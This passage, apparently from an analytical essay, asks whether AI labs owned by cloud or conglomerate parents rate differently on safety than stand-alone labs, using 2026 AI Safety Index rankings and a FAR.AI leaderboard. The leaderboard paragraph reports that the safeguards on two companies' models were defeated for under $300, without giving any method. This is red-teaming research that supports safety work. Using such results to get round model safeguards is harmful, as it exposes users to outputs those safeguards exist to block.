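A cloud company has less incentive to restrain a release than a training run, because it earns fees when customers use a new model. Its power to withhold chips is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic's main contracts run into the 2030s, and a supplier that withheld promised chips over a safety worry might be breaking its own contract. The one time a cloud partner clearly changed the outcome of a struggle over a lab's leadership, in November 2023, it weakened the board that was supposed to restrain the lab's managers. A regulator would be a better check, since it doesn't own shares in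 the labs or sell their models.

### Safety ratings by type of owner

A large effect of ownership on safety might show up in independent ratings. For the *AI Safety Index* of July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a company survey. They considered evidence up to 3 June, by which time SpaceX had bought xAI.

| Type of owner | Labs and their places | Average place |
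|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Anthropic 1st, OpenAI 2nd, Zhipu (Z.ai) 5th, DeepSeek 8th, Mistral 9th | 5 |
| Integrated | Google DeepMind 3rd, Meta 4th, Alibaba 6th, xAI 7th | 5 |

Stand-alone and integrated labs have the same average rank in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Stand-alone labs took the top two places and the bottom two, with the integrated labs mostly in between. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

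The top two labs in the index are both stand-alone, but that is weak evidence that independence helps. Five of the nine labs are stand-alone, so there would be a 28% chance of this result (5/9 × 4/8) even if ownership made no difference. Anthropic's founders set it up to work on safety, so its score may reflect their purpose more than who its shareholders are. The index combines governance and transparency with technical testing, and eWEEK points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

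A narrower test with even fewer cases points the same way. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research group FAR.AI measured the cost of defeating the safeguards of four models. The safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's were each defeated for under $300. If two of the four labs had passed at random, there would be a one-in-six chance that they were the two stand-alone labs.

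Comparing a lab's ratings before and after a purchase would be better evidence, but xAI is the only case. It ranked fourth in the December 2025 index (Fortune, 2025) and seventh in the next one, after SpaceX bought it. But Musk controlled xAI throughout, and Meta, which has always been integrated, rose from sixth to fourth over the same months.
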